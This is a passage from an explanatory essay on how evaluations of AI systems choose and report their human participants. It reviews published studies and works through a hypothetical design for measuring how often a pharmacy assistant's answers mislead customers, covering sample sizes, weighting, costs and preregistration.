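The recruitment is harder to defend. Shi and colleagues put out open calls on social media and hoped for a range of ages, but all 34 participants were under 30, and at least 16 studied or worked in computing, machine learning or human–computer interaction. The researchers say that young adults are among the most active users of generative AI. That justifies studying young adults but doesn't explain why nobody older took part, which was probably a matter of convenience. The narrow sample matters less in an interview study meant to find different kinds of reaction than it would in a survey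 meant to estimate how common each reaction is.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find a language model's answers. The study excluded people who had worked professionally on developing AI, because the questionnaire is for non-expert users and specialists might interpret the questions differently. This is a sound reason. The 193 participants were a convenience sample recruited through university announcements and online advertisements, and the paper states that the sample can't support claims about how answers differ by age, education, culture or expertise. That statement prevents some misuse of the results, but readers also need to know whether people who answer university announcements are likely to find the models more or less reliable than other users do.

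*Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* describes a Brazilian test in which health professionals evaluated instructions written by AI. The evaluators had to work in the national health system and be legally entitled to prescribe. This requirement suits a claim about accuracy, because prescribers can tell whether instructions match a prescription. A claim about whether patients understand the instructions would require having patients read them.

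The researchers invited 1,111 people, of whom 134 consented and 62 completed at least one evaluation. They had aimed for at least 60, partly because no agreed sample size exists for this kind of test, and relied on *saturation*, the point at which further participants stop adding new themes. Saturation can justify the size of a study that collects opinions, but it can't show that a percentage is precise. The 62 who took part were under 6 per cent of those invited, and may have been unusually interested in AI.

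### How often evaluations say who took part

Most published evaluations disclose less than these three. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, covering 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text. The team used an AI model to extract the details, after finding that its labels matched a carefully checked set of human labels about as well as human readers' labels matched one another's. The papers gave some information about recruitment for 90 per cent of tasks and about expertise for 87 per cent, but about language proficiency for only 24 per cent and training for 19 per cent. Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less than those that used them to build a dataset.

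Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long AI-generated texts. Of these papers, 65 per cent did not name a recruitment platform. This is compatible with the 90 per cent figure, because a paper can mention crowdworkers without naming the platform, and researchers who recruit their colleagues have no platform to name. Twenty-nine per cent of the papers gave no demographic information. Among the rest, half had recruited domain experts, 31 per cent students and 13 per cent the papers' own authors.

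The typical paper that reported the number of raters had three, and none of the 284 papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size. Only 19 per cent discussed any limitations of their human evaluation, so at most about a fifth can have explained the consequences of their choice of raters. Mei and colleagues counted a point as reported if a paper gave any information on it, so adequate reporting must be rarer still.

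Some evaluations also recruit people whose answers can't support the evaluation's claim. *SPHERE* (2025), which proposes a standard way to document evaluations of systems that people use, reviewed 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations. Three recruited domain experts. The others gave no details of users' backgrounds or relied on crowdworkers and students, who may not resemble the intended users.

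In health care, researchers more often ask experts and leave out the public. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covers 24 studies of AI-generated information for patients. Thirteen relied on small expert panels, usually of two to five people, and two did not state how many evaluators they had. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* found that most of its 26 clinical studies used only clinicians from a single specialty, and just two used only non-clinicians.

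### When users should judge and when experts should

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that if end users need to agree with a system's decisions, developers should train and evaluate it on judgements that represent those users. Their examples include deciding whether a comment is toxic and choosing the main points of a meeting.

Kraus and Kroll's argument depends on how subjective the task is. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so raters who disagree with it have made a mistake. But when raters decide whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is worth recording. Kraus and Kroll warn against using detailed rules to remove that disagreement. They describe a study of television violence in which researchers worked so hard to make raters agree that *America's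 Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Kraus and Kroll applied their method to two filters that a technology company was considering for an AI assistant, to block questions that might produce inappropriate answers. On 7,795 test questions, one filter blocked 988 that the other let through. They took 50 of these and asked 80 people on Prolific whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Participants mostly said yes, so Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter filter.

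Their evidence doesn't quite support that choice. Nobody asked participants whether the assistant should answer the question, and someone can think a question calls for an opinion and still want the assistant to answer it. Participants also weren't necessarily users of the assistant. Kraus and Kroll selected them to match its users on characteristics such as education, age and country, but that can't ensure they share those users' preferences. The researchers acknowledge that crowdwork platforms are no replacement for recruiting from a narrow community.

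Using experts is easiest to justify when users can't detect the error. Customers who don't know that a supplement can cause bleeding may approve of an answer that leaves out the warning, and asking more customers who also don't know this would not help.

The arguments for asking users and for asking experts conflict only if one group has to make every judgement. The choice between them depends on whether something other than users' opinions determines the right answer. A meeting summary is good largely because the people who need it find that it covers the right points, whereas a supplement is dangerous with blood thinners whatever customers think. To measure whether an answer about the supplement misleads, an evaluator needs customers to show how they interpret "healthy adults" and pharmacists to say whether the answer is true under that interpretation.

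### A design for the pharmacy assistant

Suppose the chain hires an evaluator to find out how many customers the supplement answer misleads, whether buyers understood the vendor's claims, and which of models A and B misleads fewer people.

Three pharmacists, two of them from outside the chain, first write the reference answers about the supplement. They also check the vendor's claim that the assistant "always warns about interactions". Medical knowledge alone can't settle this, so they read a sample of the assistant's answers and look for missing warnings.

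The evaluator then chooses the number of customers. To measure a misled rate of about 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a random sample needs:

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323 people

This number is about the same for a chain with 10,000 customers as for one with ten million, because precision depends mainly on sample size and not on the sample's share of the population.

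A random sample of 323 customers would include only about 129 older first-time users, who make up 40 per cent of customers. If the answer misleads half of them, the margin of error for that group would be about 9 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires 385 people from that group. The evaluator therefore recruits 385 older first-time users and 323 other customers, 708 in all.

Suppose 50 per cent of the older group and 19 per cent of the others hold the false belief after reading the answer. The evaluator reports both rates, then weights the older group back to 40 per cent, which gives an overall rate of 31 per cent instead of the unweighted 36 per cent. Diamond and colleagues cite a case in which a court excluded a survey of Kansas voters partly because the expert had not weighted the answers to match the population's education and income.

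To measure the net misled rate, the evaluator gives a control output to another 708 customers, recruited the same way. If 20 per cent of them hold the false belief, the margin of error for the net rate is about 4.5 points.

The four disclosures for the customer survey might read as follows:

- *Target population:* everyone who asks the assistant about medicines.
- *Sampling frame:* a list of app users, plus people whom interviewers meet at the assistant's screens in 40 shops on weekdays.
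- *Difference:* the frame leaves out people who use the screens only on evenings and weekends, about 12 per cent of users according to the assistant's logs.
- *Likely consequences:* these people may find it harder to reach a pharmacist and so rely more on the assistant, which would make 31 per cent too low. The rate for all users must lie between 27 and 39 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

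If that range is too wide, the evaluator can send interviewers to a few shops on Saturdays.

The buyers need their own survey. Suppose 150 people from various pharmacy chains attended the vendor's demonstration. The evaluator asks them whether the assistant always warns about interactions. For a population this small, the required sample shrinks:

323 ÷ (1 + 322 ÷ 150) ≈ 103 people

Inviting all 150 is simpler, since many won't reply. If 90 answer and 27 of those hold the false belief, the rate among respondents is 30 per cent. But the rate among all 150 could be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on what the other 60 believe, so an extra round of reminders would be worthwhile. The evaluator should also check the invitation list against attendance records, because the vendor has an interest in leaving out dissatisfied buyers.

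Comparing the two models takes far more people. Suppose A misleads 31 per cent of customers and B misleads 28 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (80 per cent *power*) at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each model needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.31 × 0.69 + 0.28 × 0.72) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,600 people

With 323 people per model, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 13 per cent. The comparison doesn't need a control group, because subtracting the same control rate from both models' rates leaves the gap between them unchanged.

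### What to give up when money is short

Kraus and Kroll paid participants $4 for a survey that took less than ten minutes. At that price, testing one model with a control group would cost about $5,700 in participant payments, and comparing the two models about $29,000. Using interviewers in shops would add to both costs.

The evaluator needs the smallest sample if they drop the overall comparison and test only the groups in which the models differ most. The table lists the sample size each comparison needs for 80 per cent power.

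| Comparison | Misled by A | Misled by B | People per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 31% | 28% | 3,600 |
| Frequent AI users | 20% | 28% | 440 |
| Older first-time users | 50% | 30% | 90 |

Testing only frequent AI users and older first-time users takes about 1,060 people instead of 7,200. It would probably show that A is better for frequent users and B for older first-time users. The chain could then decide which group's mistakes matter more, but it couldn't claim that either model misleads fewer customers overall. The evaluator would need a small pilot study to learn that the gaps are this large.

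Other savings also mean giving up a claim. Without a control group, the chain can report the misled rate but can't say how much of it the answer caused. Without the buyers' survey, the vendor can't claim that buyers understood the assistant's limits. The pharmacists are probably worth keeping in any version of the study, since three people's time costs little and nobody can score the customers' answers without them.

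A small sample of the people a study is about is usually better than a large sample of other people. With 81 randomly chosen customers, the margin of error for model A is about 10 points, but the measured rate will typically differ from the true 31 per cent by about 4 points. The online panel's rate is off by 9 points however many people take part.

A company that sells in several countries may want to save money by testing in only one. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues suggests that whether this is reasonable depends partly on what the company measures. In finance and health, British and American participants did not differ significantly in how often they changed sides or became more convinced of their initial view. But in all three domains studied, they differed in their willingness to give up money. The lack of a significant difference in belief change doesn't prove that the countries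 are alike, so a company that tests only in Britain should limit its claims to Britain.

### Fixing the population before seeing the results

Suppose the chain favours model A, perhaps because it is cheaper, and learns that A misleads 31 per cent of customers while B misleads 28 per cent. Someone then proposes counting only people who have used an AI system at least five times in the past month, which removes the older first-time users. A's rate falls to 19 per cent and B's to 26, so A now looks better.

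The rule is sensible if the chain meant all along to make a claim only about regular AI users. But if it adopted the rule because it disliked the result, it has hidden the customers A misleads most. Readers can't tell which happened unless the chain recorded its choice before seeing the results.

Choosing a population after seeing the results can also produce a flattering result by chance. If the assistant misleads 30 per cent of people in each of five regions, and the evaluator surveys 60 people in each, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 23 per cent. An evaluator who then finds a reason to focus on that region will understate the rate, perhaps without meaning to.

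*Preregistration* means filing a dated public plan before collecting data, which makes such changes visible. Bean and colleagues preregistered their study of medical chatbots. The pharmacy chain's plan should name the target population, the shares used for weighting, and the rules for screening and excluding people. It should also give the questions, how the evaluator will score them, the sample sizes, and the smallest difference between models that would change the chain's decision.

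Diamond and colleagues advise against involving lawyers in administering a survey or interpreting its results. The vendor's sales team has a similar interest in the outcome and should have no say in which respondents count.

The evaluator may still learn something during the study that justifies changing the population. If interviews show that many carers use the assistant on behalf of patients, it would be a mistake to exclude carers just because they weren't in the plan. The evaluator can add them, report the rate with and without them, and explain when and why the population changed.
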